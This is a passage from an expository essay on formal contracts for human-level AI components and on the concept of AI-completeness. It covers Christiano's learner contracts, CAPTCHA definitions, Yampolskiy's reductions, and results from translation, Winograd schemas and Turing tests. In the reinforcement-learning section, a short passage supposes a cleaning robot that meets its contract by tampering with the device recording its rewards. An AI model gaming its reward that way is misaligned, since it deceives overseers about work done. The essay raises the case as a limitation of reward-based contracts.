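A function learner sees a sequence of labelled examples and predicts the label of the next point. It might watch someone file emails under "work" or "family" and then suggest where a new one belongs. Christiano counts the learner as Hugh-level if, after it trains on any sequence of data, its next guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's. Let $D_i$ be the first $i$ examples, $x_{i+1}$ the next point and $y_{i+1}$ its true label. With $L$ for the learner's guess, $H$ for Hugh's and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong guess, the condition is

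$$E[\ell(L(D_i, x_{i+1}), y_{i+1})] \;\le\; E[\ell(H(D_i, x_{i+1}), y_{i+1})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } D_i.$$

Because the condition applies after any sequence, long or short, the learner has to learn as quickly as Hugh and eventually be as accurate. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples to learn a rule that Hugh sees after five. It breaks the contract at the sixth email, even though its average over a million predictions may be excellent.

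The words "on average" cause more trouble. Suppose the average covers only the randomness in the two guesses, and the next label can be anything. The contract must then hold whether the email belongs under "work" or "family", so the learner must guess each label at least as often as Hugh does. Each guesser's probabilities add up to 1, so the learner must guess both labels exactly as often as Hugh. Under this reading the contract requires perfect imitation, and a learner that was better than Hugh at filing email would violate it.

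Christiano wanted a program that improves when its boxes improve, so this can't be what he meant. The average also has to cover the possible next labels, weighted by their probability given the data so far. That fixes the problem, but it requires a distribution over the ways a sequence might continue, and he doesn't specify one in his wording.

An average error rate can also hide which decisions were wrong. A learner that gets ten decisions in 1,000 wrong has an error rate of 1%, whether those ten are trivial or the only ones that matter. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano admitted that his solutions relied on a "nice" assumption that either the training error was very small, most of it came very early, or no small set of decisions was critical. He hoped for algorithms that could tolerate a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments, or for plausible guarantees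 that would rule such failures out.

Researchers now test this kind of ability directly. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to get much better at a board game by playing it ten times. Ou's result is about how much a model improves, whereas Christiano's contract is about how well it performs after each amount of practice. A model that starts well below Hugh and improves as much as he does will stay below him, and a model that starts at his final level could match him on that game without learning anything.

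### Embodied reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner acts in an environment and receives rewards from time to time. Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of those rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today. Christiano calls the learner Hugh-level if, "following any sequence of observations", its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's. For a sequence of observations $o$, the contract is

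$$E_{w \sim P(w \mid o)}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_k \;\Big|\; \text{box acts}\Big] \;\ge\; E_{w \sim P(w \mid o)}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_k \;\Big|\; \text{Hugh acts}\Big] \quad \text{for every } o.$$

Here $w$ is the agent's physical situation, and $P(w \mid o)$ is the probability of that situation given what the agent has observed.

The comparison starts afresh after every possible history, including histories that a good agent would rarely get into. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 10 on a normal day. When the box controls the robot, it gets locked out of the building on 1% of days and scores 0 on those days. When Hugh operates it, he gets locked out on 5% of days, but he finds another way in and still scores 6. From the start of the day, the box has the higher expected score, 9.9 against Hugh's 9.8. But after a history that ends at a locked door, the box's expected score is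 0 and Hugh's is 6, so the box isn't Hugh-level. This strictness is useful to a programmer, who may want to start an agent in the middle of a job that someone else has botched.

It also makes the contract very hard to check, because nobody can stage every history. Observations don't settle what situation the agent is in either, since a camera image of a closed door could show a locked door or a stiff one. Christiano took the expectation over "our subjective distribution" for an agent that has made those observations, so two people with different beliefs could run the same tests, agree on every result and still disagree about whether the box is Hugh-level.

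The contract covers only rewards. Christiano pointed out in the same document that agents with a lot of autonomy may find ways to get rewards without doing the work. A robot could easily meet the contract without cleaning anything if it tampered with the device that records its rewards.

### A contract with a stated distribution

All three contracts involve averages, but only the reinforcement learning contract specifies the distribution to average over. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) made the distribution part of the problem. They were designing tests that most people can pass and current programs cannot, which websites use to keep out bots, and they wanted definitions precise enough for proofs.

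They define an AI problem as a triple $(S, D, f)$. $S$ is a set of instances, $D$ is a probability distribution over them, and $f$ gives the correct answer to each. In a test that asks users to read a distorted word, $S$ is the set of possible pictures, $D$ describes how the website picks a word and a distortion, and $f$ maps each picture to its word. For some fraction of people above zero, the chance of answering a random instance correctly must exceed a threshold $\delta$. The problem is $(\delta, \tau)$-solved if there is a program $A$ that takes time at most $\tau$ on any input and satisfies

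$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D,\, r}[A_r(x) = f(x)] \ge \delta,$$

where $r$ is the program's own randomness. The problem is $(\delta, \tau)$-hard if no current program solves it in this sense and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

People have a much smaller role here than Hugh has in Christiano's contracts. They only show that the task is humanly possible, and the program then has to reach $\delta$. The program's running time is limited on every input, but people may take as long as they like, even if finishing would take hundreds of years.

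The success rate is an average over $D$, so the definition permits consistent failure on one kind of question, which "never predictably worse" forbids. If a tenth of the questions are medical, a program that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is a $(0.9, \tau)$ solution. This does no harm in a bot test, because the website generates each picture from a word, so the distribution is known exactly and so is the answer. A programmer who builds on a general question-answerer doesn't control the distribution, since the queries come from the program and its users. If the queries don't follow $D$, $\delta$ is what Bottou would call a weak contract.

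von Ahn and colleagues asked readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye". They wanted something simple that covered some problems the field agreed were hard. It did its job in their proofs, which turn any program that passes the test often enough into a $(\delta, \tau)$ solution to a hard AI problem, and count the running time of both.

### Whole tasks and half-second functions

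A contract can cover a whole task, such as forecasting an election, or one of the small mental steps involved. Christiano expected the steering problem to become harder with "scaling down", his term for moving from boxes that perform high-level tasks towards boxes that perform functions of the brain, such as perception, intuition and motor control.

To describe a learner that is as good as a person who spends 500 milliseconds on each example, one can keep the formula for online learning and replace Hugh's considered guess with his guess after half a second. This works when other people can check the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a dog.

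Most of what goes on in half a second of thought has no such answer. Someone who spends ten minutes forecasting an election goes through 1,200 half-seconds and produces a number to score only at the end. Along the way, the forecaster may remember a poll, feel that it is unreliable and turn to something else. Whether it was right to distrust the poll depends on what the forecaster does next, so a contract for this one step would have to describe many of the others. Performance on a whole task can be measured by what happens in the world, such as whether the candidate wins, but the writer of the contract has to invent a measure for small steps.

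Even if every small box meets its contract, the whole system may not do its task. Christiano's example was people. Their goals would be very hard to work out by looking at a brain, and someone given a task that doesn't serve those goals may pursue a different agenda. A machine built from human-like parts might be just as unpredictable. If it made bad forecasts as a result, it would break a contract for the whole forecasting task, but it might still meet separate contracts for perception and memory.

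### Contracts that no system can meet

A contract that only requires a box to do at least as well as Hugh is possible to meet, because Hugh meets it. Absolute requirements are riskier. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that three attractive ones cannot all hold together. Their definitions are:

- An *AI system* takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. It may use randomness.
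- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, so that it answers every instance correctly or abstains. If a randomised system has any chance of answering an instance, its answer must be correct.
- A system is *trusted* by a set of people if every one of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
- A system is a *human-level reasoning system* if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, the system can also solve that instance with some probability above zero.

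Their theorem is that a system that is both accurate and trusted by some set of people cannot be a human-level reasoning system. The proof adapts the arguments that Gödel and Turing used to find limits to mathematics and computation. Take a system $A$ whose task is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. Now write a program $Q$ that takes another program $P$ and a record $T$, and does the following:

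1. Check that $T$ is a genuine step-by-step record of $A$ examining $P$. If it isn't, stop.
2. If $T$ does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", stop.
3. Otherwise run $P$ with $P$ and $T$ as its input, and output something different from whatever $P$ outputs.

If $A$ is accurate, $Q$ always stops, because it only runs programs that $A$ has correctly judged to be well-behaved. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore solve this instance by proving in a few lines that $Q$ is well-behaved, but $A$ can never reach that verdict. If it did, someone could give $Q$ a copy of itself and the record of $A$ reaching the verdict. At step 3, $Q$ would then run itself on that same input and output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

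Training a new version of $A$ to recognise $Q$ doesn't help, because the new version has a $Q$ of its own. Settling for rough probabilities doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that must either estimate a program's chance of halting to within 0.25 or abstain. Any such system that always finishes will always abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Christiano's question-answerer can't abstain, so no box of that kind could be this well calibrated on every program.

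"Human-level" is a very demanding term here, since a system that fails on even one of infinitely many instances doesn't qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't argue that human reasoning is superior in general. The people in the proof outperform $A$ only because they assume that $A$ is accurate, and someone who doubts this has no proof about $Q$. But a contract is supposed to justify that assumption. A programmer wants a box that satisfies its contract and also wants to rely on it, so the theorem rules out a contract that people might like to write, which says that the box is never wrong and can solve everything that a human can prove.

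The simplest repair is to weaken "every instance". The contract can cover a distribution in which programs like $Q$ almost never occur, or it can exclude programs that contain the box. Bellare and Rogaway similarly required that a protocol not depend on the particular hash function, and ordinary engineering needs eventually led people to break that requirement. The same could easily happen here, since a company that uses an AI system to check software that calls the same system is already outside the contract.

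## Showing that a task is AI-complete

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, and researchers used it for years before anyone tried to prove that a task qualified. At first it meant that a problem was as hard as all of AI. Christiano's definition also requires that a black box for the task be usable as a component.

### What the term has meant

In a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, Erik Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem and wrote that a solution to any one problem in AI would bring solutions to all the rest. By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, for problems whose solution "presupposes" a human-level intelligence. The examples were human-level vision and human-level understanding of language. The 2003 entry has nearly the same wording, including the gloss "just too hard", with the year updated.

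In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1992 encyclopedia article that he later revised, Shapiro applied the term "AI-complete" to whole areas of research. He wrote that solving any of these areas is "equivalent to solving the entire AI problem". He argued that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people have put, or could put, almost all their knowledge into language, and understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He included learning because one could send the ultimate learning machine to school, and vision if one took "interpreting" an image broadly enough.

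Several of these arguments show at most that a solver must contain general intelligence, not that anyone could use that intelligence for other tasks. A box that translates English into French as well as a professional would have to know something about moving pianos to translate "The piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", because the French for "it" is *il* if it refers to the piano and *elle* if it refers to the door. But a programmer who asked this box for the capital of Peru would only get the question back in French.

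The programmer could still get some answers out of it. Changing "wide" to "narrow" changes the pronoun to *elle*, so the translation gives a one-bit answer to a question about pianos and doors. To prove that translation is AI-complete in Christiano's sense, someone would have to show how to encode a very wide range of questions in sentences like this.

Chow (2007) suggested another meaning in *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Under his definition, a problem is AI-complete if the methods that produced a solver for it could also produce a solver for any problem that needs intelligence. He noted that this differs from a reduction, because the solver for one problem may not be directly useful for another. Tic-tac-toe fails his test because the methods for solving it are no help in producing first-rate original mathematics.

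Of these meanings, only Christiano's fits the black-box model. The other meanings depend on whether a solver has general intelligence inside it or whether its developers could reuse their methods, and a contract covers neither. Everyday use is looser still. According to LessWrong's entry, people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, despite attempts to define it mathematically.

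### A Turing machine with a person inside

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007), presented at AAAI's *Commonsense 2007* symposium, was one of those attempts. Eyal Amir thought that AI researchers had gone wrong by splitting hard problems into parts and solving each part in isolation. According to a University of Illinois description of his project, he aimed for a theory that relates the fundamental problems to each other.

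A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted Turing machine can also query a person. The complexity of an algorithm on this machine is a pair, $\langle \Phi_H, \Phi_M \rangle$, which counts the person's work and the machine's work separately. Reading a printed text of length $n$ has complexity $\langle O(1), \mathrm{poly}(n) \rangle$. The person's work stays below a fixed limit however long the text is, while the machine's work grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The person might label one sample of each letter and leave the rest to the machine.

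Conversation needs more of the person's time. If the person remembers what has been said, the machine only has to pass on each new sentence, so it sends 20 sentences for a 20-sentence conversation. If the person forgets everything between questions, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sentences. For a conversation of $n$ sentences, the machine's work then grows with $n^2$, and so does the person's if it includes reading time. Language models are like the forgetful person, because their input at every turn includes the conversation so far.

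How work is divided between person and machine can depend on the algorithm as well as the problem. For example, one method of sorting images uses only the person, while another relies on the person less. Shahaf and Amir hoped their classification would let researchers measure progress across AI as a whole, instead of using a different quantity for every problem.

They also described several kinds of human oracle, which Yampolskiy restates. In complexity theory, a language is a set of strings, such as all the digital pictures that contain a dog, and deciding the language means determining whether a string belongs to it. The simplest human oracle is a set of languages $L_i$ that the person can decide in constant time. A timed oracle pairs each language with a function $f_i$, and the person needs $f_i(|x|)$ steps for a string $x$ of length $|x|$. A probabilistic oracle pairs each language with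 a number $p_i$, the chance that the person answers correctly. Another version has a utility function, because people do better work when they are paid.

The probabilistic oracle is the most like a real person, but $p_i$ is only one number for a whole language. Someone who is right about 95% of the pictures may be wrong about every picture of a wolf. Each language has its own $p_i$, though, so the designer of a reduction can use the figure for the kind of question used in the reduction, if someone has measured it.

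### Yampolskiy's definitions

Yampolskiy wanted a theory that would do for AI what NP-completeness had done for computer science. He began with an imaginary function that takes a string, shows it to people and returns their answer as another string. One version, HumanBest, is a "union of minds" that can do whatever any person can do. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds, or a "wisdom of crowds" answer when averaging would make no sense.

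A computer may help the people in Yampolskiy's human oracle only by converting data, for example by playing a string of bits as a video. Yampolskiy set this limit because a person with full use of a computer can do much more than a person alone. Christiano lets Hugh use a computer to process data as well as convert it. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers in a second is therefore within Hugh's abilities but not the oracle's.

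An AI problem, in Yampolskiy's theory, is one that the human oracle can solve. He then defines three classes:

- A problem is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve it themselves.
- A problem is *AI-easy* if a program with an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

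Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge types questions and a machine passes if the judge can't tell its answers from a person's. People can pass by definition, so the test is an AI problem. He also shows that any AI problem can be converted into a Turing test in polynomial time. An AI problem has an input string that states it and an output string that solves it, so the judge can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. The conversion is quick because it only copies strings.

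He then reduces the Turing test to question answering. A program passes each of the judge's remarks to a question-answering box and returns the box's answer. This works only if a question can include information from earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought that machines could already handle stand-alone questions, and cited IBM's Watson, which had done very well against champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*.

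The next reduction goes from question answering to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads a written question aloud to the speech box. If the box's contract only requires an accurate transcript, the program gets back the question it started with. The reduction works only if the contract requires the box to reply to what it hears, and a box that does this already answers questions.

Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is programming from a description in ordinary language. To pass the Turing test with a programming box, we ask it for a program that responds to the judge's latest remark as an average person would. This reduction also relies on the box to work out the reply, since a human programmer could complete the assignment by thinking of a reply and writing one line of code to print it. Yampolskiy didn't class programming as AI-complete, because it includes assignments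 that nobody was known to be able to do, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test.

He argued that chess fails because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so the arrangement carries at most $64 \log_2 13 \approx 237$ bits, or about 30 characters of text. Details such as whose turn it is add a few more bits, but most of a judge's questions still won't fit.

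Yampolskiy's argument has a gap, because a reduction can make many queries. A program can build a long reply from a box that returns only one bit per query. Chess is limited by its small input instead. Each answer depends only on the position in that query, so the program can't split a long question across several queries.

### What the Turing test proof assumes

The proof works only for a test of unlimited scope. A judge who types 40 words a minute for five minutes can send 200 words, which is too few to state many of the problems that people solve at work. The judge must also be willing to wait, since some problems take people years. A machine could pass every five-minute test and still be unable to write a textbook, so the proof doesn't apply to practical Turing tests.

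The proof also depends on which people set the standard. Suppose AI problems are the ones HumanBest can solve, including a theorem that only one living person could prove. A judge who expects an ordinary person will recognize a machine that proves the theorem on request, so to seem human the machine has to say it can't, which leaves the problem unsolved. The proof works if HumanAverage sets the standard for both the problems and the test, but then it covers only what the average person can do.

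The most serious weakness is that the result follows directly from the definitions. An AI problem is any task in which people turn one string into another, and passing the test means responding to any string as people would. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a reply to Chow, called Turing's imitation game "practically the definition". The proof that 3-SAT is NP-complete has to show how clauses of three terms can represent the working of any program that checks a solution. By contrast, Yampolskiy's proof only has to copy a string, and it shows that a box which can do everything people do in writing can do each of those things.

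The polynomial-time requirement also excludes little here. It concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through only about 7 billion words. Unless the oracle is a person with unlimited time, every AI problem therefore has a finite number of instances, and a program could in principle contain a table of all the answers. Such a program wouldn't need a box, so taken literally the definition would make even tic-tac-toe AI-complete. Nobody could build such a table, so a workable definition has to count the resources a program actually needs, as Christiano's measure of usefulness does.

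McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, another message in the same discussion, wrote that the idea was worthwhile even though no one had proved anything AI-complete. He suggested a much less circular candidate, the task of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its terms. First-order logic builds statements out of words like "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists", and mathematicians can write the axioms of set theory in it. With a box that decided validity and found examples for "there exists" claims, one could solve any problem that can be formulated in the logic.

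No computer program can decide validity for every sentence. Shipman therefore replied that the problem looks AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that computers can't. McCarthy's candidate has the advantage that logic is a far narrower language than conversation, so encoding a problem in it is a nontrivial step. But the box must be right even about sentences far too long and complex for a person to judge.

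### A reply in 1,000 questions

A system that only answers yes/no questions seems too limited to hold a conversation, so reducing conversation to yes/no questions would be more informative than the Turing test proof. Christiano listed answering yes/no questions among his examples when he introduced AI-complete tasks, but he gave no reduction. We can build one in the same way as the search for three mutual friends.

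Suppose for now that the box is always right. Someone asks "Is the library open on Sunday?" and a program has to reply in 125 characters, with spaces at the end if the reply is shorter. In a common encoding each character takes eight bits, so the reply is 1,000 bits long. The program builds the reply one bit at a time, starting with none. At each step it gives the box the message, the bits so far, and the question "Does some good reply begin with these bits followed by a 1?" If the answer is yes, the program adds a 1, and otherwise it adds a 0.

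If the library is open and a good reply has to start with a capital letter, the first eight queries go like this:

| Query | Bits in question | Characters whose code starts this way | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None in plain English text | No |
| 2 | 01 | All letters and some symbols | Yes |
| 3 | 011 | Small letters and some symbols | No |
| 4 | 0101 | P to Z and some symbols | Yes |
| 5 | 01011 | X, Y, Z and some symbols | Yes |
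| 6 | 010111 | Symbols only | No |
| 7 | 0101101 | Z and one symbol | No |
| 8 | 01011001 | Y | Yes |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers form 01011001, the code for Y. The program continues this way until it has a whole reply, perhaps "Yes, from ten until four." If a good reply exists at the start, then after each step at least one good reply begins with the bits chosen so far, so the result after 1,000 steps must be good. The program doesn't have to search through the $2^{1000}$ possible strings.

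The same code can produce a plan or a computer program, as long as the result can be written as a string and "good" has a definite meaning. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the string's length, so a complexity theorist would call the reduction efficient. But it doesn't meet Christiano's standard of usefulness, because H, the box that consults Hugh himself, would return the whole reply in a single call. If each call takes a minute, H finishes in a minute and the code takes 16 hours and 40 minutes.

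### Why human-level performance can get lost

The assumption that the box is always right is a bigger problem than the slowness. An oracle for an NP problem answers every query correctly, however strange, but a Hugh-level box only has to do as well as Hugh, who isn't good at questions like these.

By query 500 the program has 499 bits, which make 62 characters and three bits of the next. Hugh's computer can display the 62 characters as text. If the three remaining bits are 011, Hugh in effect has to decide whether some good reply continues with a letter from p to z. To do that, he has to think of all the ways the unfinished sentence might go on. He will often be unsure and sometimes wrong, and a single wrong answer can commit the program to a letter that no good reply has there.

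The contract does not prevent this. If Hugh can do no better than a probability of 0.5 on these queries, a box that always returns 0.5 is Hugh-level on them, and a program that relies on it has to choose its bits at random. Yet Hugh could type a good reply about the library in a few seconds. In this case, human-level performance at yes/no questions does not produce human-level performance at replying to messages, even though the reduction is correct.

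We can test for this failure without an AI system by having Hugh take the box's place. He answers the program's queries one at a time, and we compare the program's output with what he writes when he gets the message directly. If the program does much worse, we can't expect a box that only matches Hugh to fix the problem.

Even a reduction that passes this check can fail with a box that has a lower squared error than Hugh, which is what the contract measures. Suppose Hugh always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51, so his squared error is $0.49^2 = 0.2401$. The box gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 80% of the queries and 0 on the rest, with no predictable pattern, so its average squared error is 0.2. If the program counts anything above 0.5 as a yes, it gets all 1,000 bits right with Hugh but about 200 wrong with the box. This happens because the program uses only which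 side of 0.5 each probability falls on, and a lower average squared error doesn't guarantee that more of them fall on the correct side.

The other candidates have the same difficulty. A person can judge a short sentence of logic, but a problem from set theory written out in full would be unreadable. Chess is similar if boards can be any size. Chow observed that chess and Go seem to belong to a higher complexity class than theorem-proving, once one puts some bound on size. A perfect player on huge boards could therefore help to find proofs, if somebody encoded the search for a proof as a position. A player only as good as a person would probably be useless for this, because nobody has experience of such positions.

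A reduction therefore has to ask questions that people answer well. Hugh would find it much easier to say whether "Yes, the library is" makes a sensible start to a reply. Suppose the program has a list of 1,024 common words and tries each of them in every position. A reply of 20 words could take 20,480 queries. The program could instead show Hugh half the list, ask whether it contains a sensible next word, and keep halving the list until one word is left. That takes ten queries per word, or 200 in all, but Hugh has to look through 512 words to answer the first query for each position.

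Shahaf and Amir's oracles describe this choice well. Each kind of query is a separate language, with its own time $f_i$ and its own probability $p_i$ of a correct answer. For the bit-by-bit program, the relevant $p_i$ is the one for questions about unfinished bit strings, and a high score on questions about elections or medicine doesn't establish it.

The easiest query for Hugh would be a request to write the reply, but a box that accepts that request can already do the task. The same is true of the Turing test proof, which avoids odd queries because its queries request only the task itself. A programmer learns more from reductions in which the box's task is very different from the target, but these are also the most likely to need questions that nobody is used to answering.

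### Asking what Hugh would write

A programmer might try to avoid the problem by changing the question to "If Hugh replied to this message, would the next bit be a 1?" This removes the vague word "good", and whatever Hugh would write is at Hugh's level by definition. It would work with a perfect predictor. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the bits of a reply. The probability that Hugh writes it is

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

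If the box returned each factor exactly, the program could choose every bit at random with the right probability. It would then produce each possible reply exactly as often as Hugh does.

A Hugh-level box only has to predict Hugh as well as he can predict himself. In *The steering problem*, Christiano wrote that making accurate predictions about a human is "itself a superhuman skill". Alice may do worse by doing what she thinks Bob would do than by using her own judgement, no matter how smart Bob is.

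Some of the uncertainty is harmless. Hugh may not know whether he would write "it's open" or "it is open", and either will do. Mistakes about bits he would never write cause the damage. If the box gives such bits a probability of 1% at every step, a program that samples from its probabilities will include about ten of them in every 1,000 bits. After one of them, the text is no longer something Hugh would have written, and the question of how he would continue it has no clear answer.

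Language models write well in much the same way, producing text one piece at a time. But their developers train them to predict the next piece, so they have had the most practice at a question that is strange to Hugh, and may be far better at it than he is. The contract only requires a box to match Hugh on such questions, so the success of language models is no evidence that a box which did no more than that could write as well as he does.

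## Comparing claims of AI-completeness with what machines later did

If a task is AI-complete, programmers should be able to use a system that masters it to build many other abilities. Machines have now mastered some version of several tasks that researchers suspected were AI-complete, so we can compare those claims with what followed.

Calling a task AI-complete means claiming that someone could build the other abilities from a black box that performs it. A translation system that plays chess badly therefore doesn't refute the claim that translation is AI-complete. A modern language model that translates, programs and converses well may not support the claim either, since it was trained on examples of all three and that may be why it does them well. The most informative cases are systems that mastered one task and were trained on little else.

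### Machine translation

Yampolskiy listed machine translation as a strong candidate for AI-completeness, but did not prove that it is AI-complete. The argument for its AI-completeness is older than the term. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia, and he thought building one was hopeless.

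In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched human translators on Chinese news stories put into English, based on raters who scored one sentence at a time. Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators the same output as whole articles, and the professionals preferred the human versions. The system had matched human translators only on separate news sentences.

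The system could only translate, and nobody found a way to use it to produce plans or proofs. The claim that translation is AI-complete might still hold for a box that translates anything as well as a professional, including contracts, jokes and poems. Today's language models come much closer to that, but they have learned so much besides translation that we can't use them to tell which abilities translation alone would provide.

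Translation did better by Chow's definition, which requires only the methods, not the solver itself, to carry over to other tasks. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. Their translation systems were little use for other tasks, but nearly all large language models since then have used the design, and it has proved useful for a wide range of other tasks.

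### Winograd schemas

The sentence about the piano and the door is half of a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, with the difference changing what a pronoun refers to. In Terry Winograd's original example, from 1972, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences as an alternative to the Turing test. People find them easy, a search engine can't answer them by counting which words occur together, and a machine can't avoid them by changing the subject. Levesque expected that a machine would need to know about everyday life, and reason with that knowledge, to do well.

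The best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58%, short of the 90% required for the prize. By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar puzzles had passed 90% on the standard collection. That year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new puzzles, after filtering out many that a machine could solve from telltale patterns in the wording. The best system scored 79% on WinoGrande, and people scored 94%. Some of the earlier success probably came from such patterns.

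Levesque set the kind of question and the standard before anyone knew the result, so it is hard to argue that the machines were given the wrong test. The systems that passed could choose between two nouns, but they could not use their everyday knowledge for anything else. However, Levesque's claim was weaker than AI-completeness. He argued that success would be evidence of common sense, and did not propose using a pronoun resolver to build other abilities. The results count against his claim and weaken any argument that a task must be AI-complete because people use general knowledge to do it.

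### The Turing test

Yampolskiy's proof concerns a Turing test of unlimited length, but the tests people run last a few minutes. Their results have depended heavily on the rules. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges. It ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize. On the public website Human or Not, visitors chatted briefly with either a person or a bot and recognised the bots only 60% of the time.

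In Turing's own version, the judge talks to a person and a machine together and decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. The judge exchanged text messages with the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. They also gave some of the language models a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like a particular kind of young person. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, and the figures below show how often the judge took the machine for the human.

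| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if judges did no better than chance at telling it from a person. Both models passed with the persona, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people it was compared with.

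These models passed a very limited test. A typical game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, and each message could have at most 300 characters. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The models were instructed to play a 19-year-old who liked video games, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not have "expansive world knowledge". These instructions helped the models pass, because judges who identified a witness as human based on something the witness didn't know tended to be right. A programmer who wants a black box that answers questions would have to remove them.

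Models could pass for human in a short chat well before they could do much of the work in the Remote Labor Index, a test released later in 2025. The test gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the test's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

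Yampolskiy's list of candidates also includes judging a Turing test, a conjecture he takes from Shahaf and Amir. Jones and Bergen's judges picked the real person in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. A program that tossed a coin would be right half the time, so it would judge these games better than people did. Such a program would be useless for any other task, so human-level performance at a task can't be AI-complete when people are bad at that task.

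The persona prompt is a good example of programming around a black box, because it raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73% without changing the model. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts, all of which would bring the test closer to the one in the proof, but they also note that Turing suggested five minutes.

### Programming

Yampolskiy defined programming as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets all its explicit and implicit requirements. For example, a student asked to "write a program to play Tic-Tac-Toe" knows without being told that the program shouldn't take more than a minute to move. He wrote that no software of the time could do this kind of programming outside strictly restricted domains.

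Current models easily write tic-tac-toe and far larger programs, but they have more trouble when the implicit requirements are specific to one company. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that the firm licensed from companies, where a mistake might produce a wrong bill or tax calculation. The best of eight setups, Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% (31 out of 80, if the 640 scored attempts were divided equally). The agent has to infer a company's conventions from its existing code. This is close to what Yampolskiy meant by implicit requirements, though such conventions are less widely known than the rules of tic-tac-toe.

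Yampolskiy called programming AI-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the Turing test. Later events fit this claim, since models passed a five-minute Turing test in early 2025 and still fail many ordinary programming jobs in late 2026. They support it only weakly, though, because his proof is about a much harder Turing test. His reduction also implies that someone could get a programming box to converse. Today's programming models already learned to converse from text, so nobody needs the reduction, and it would be hard to tell whether it had worked.

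### Research mathematics

Nobody proved that research mathematics is AI-complete either. The nearest thing to a claim was McCarthy's suggestion that deciding logical validity might be.

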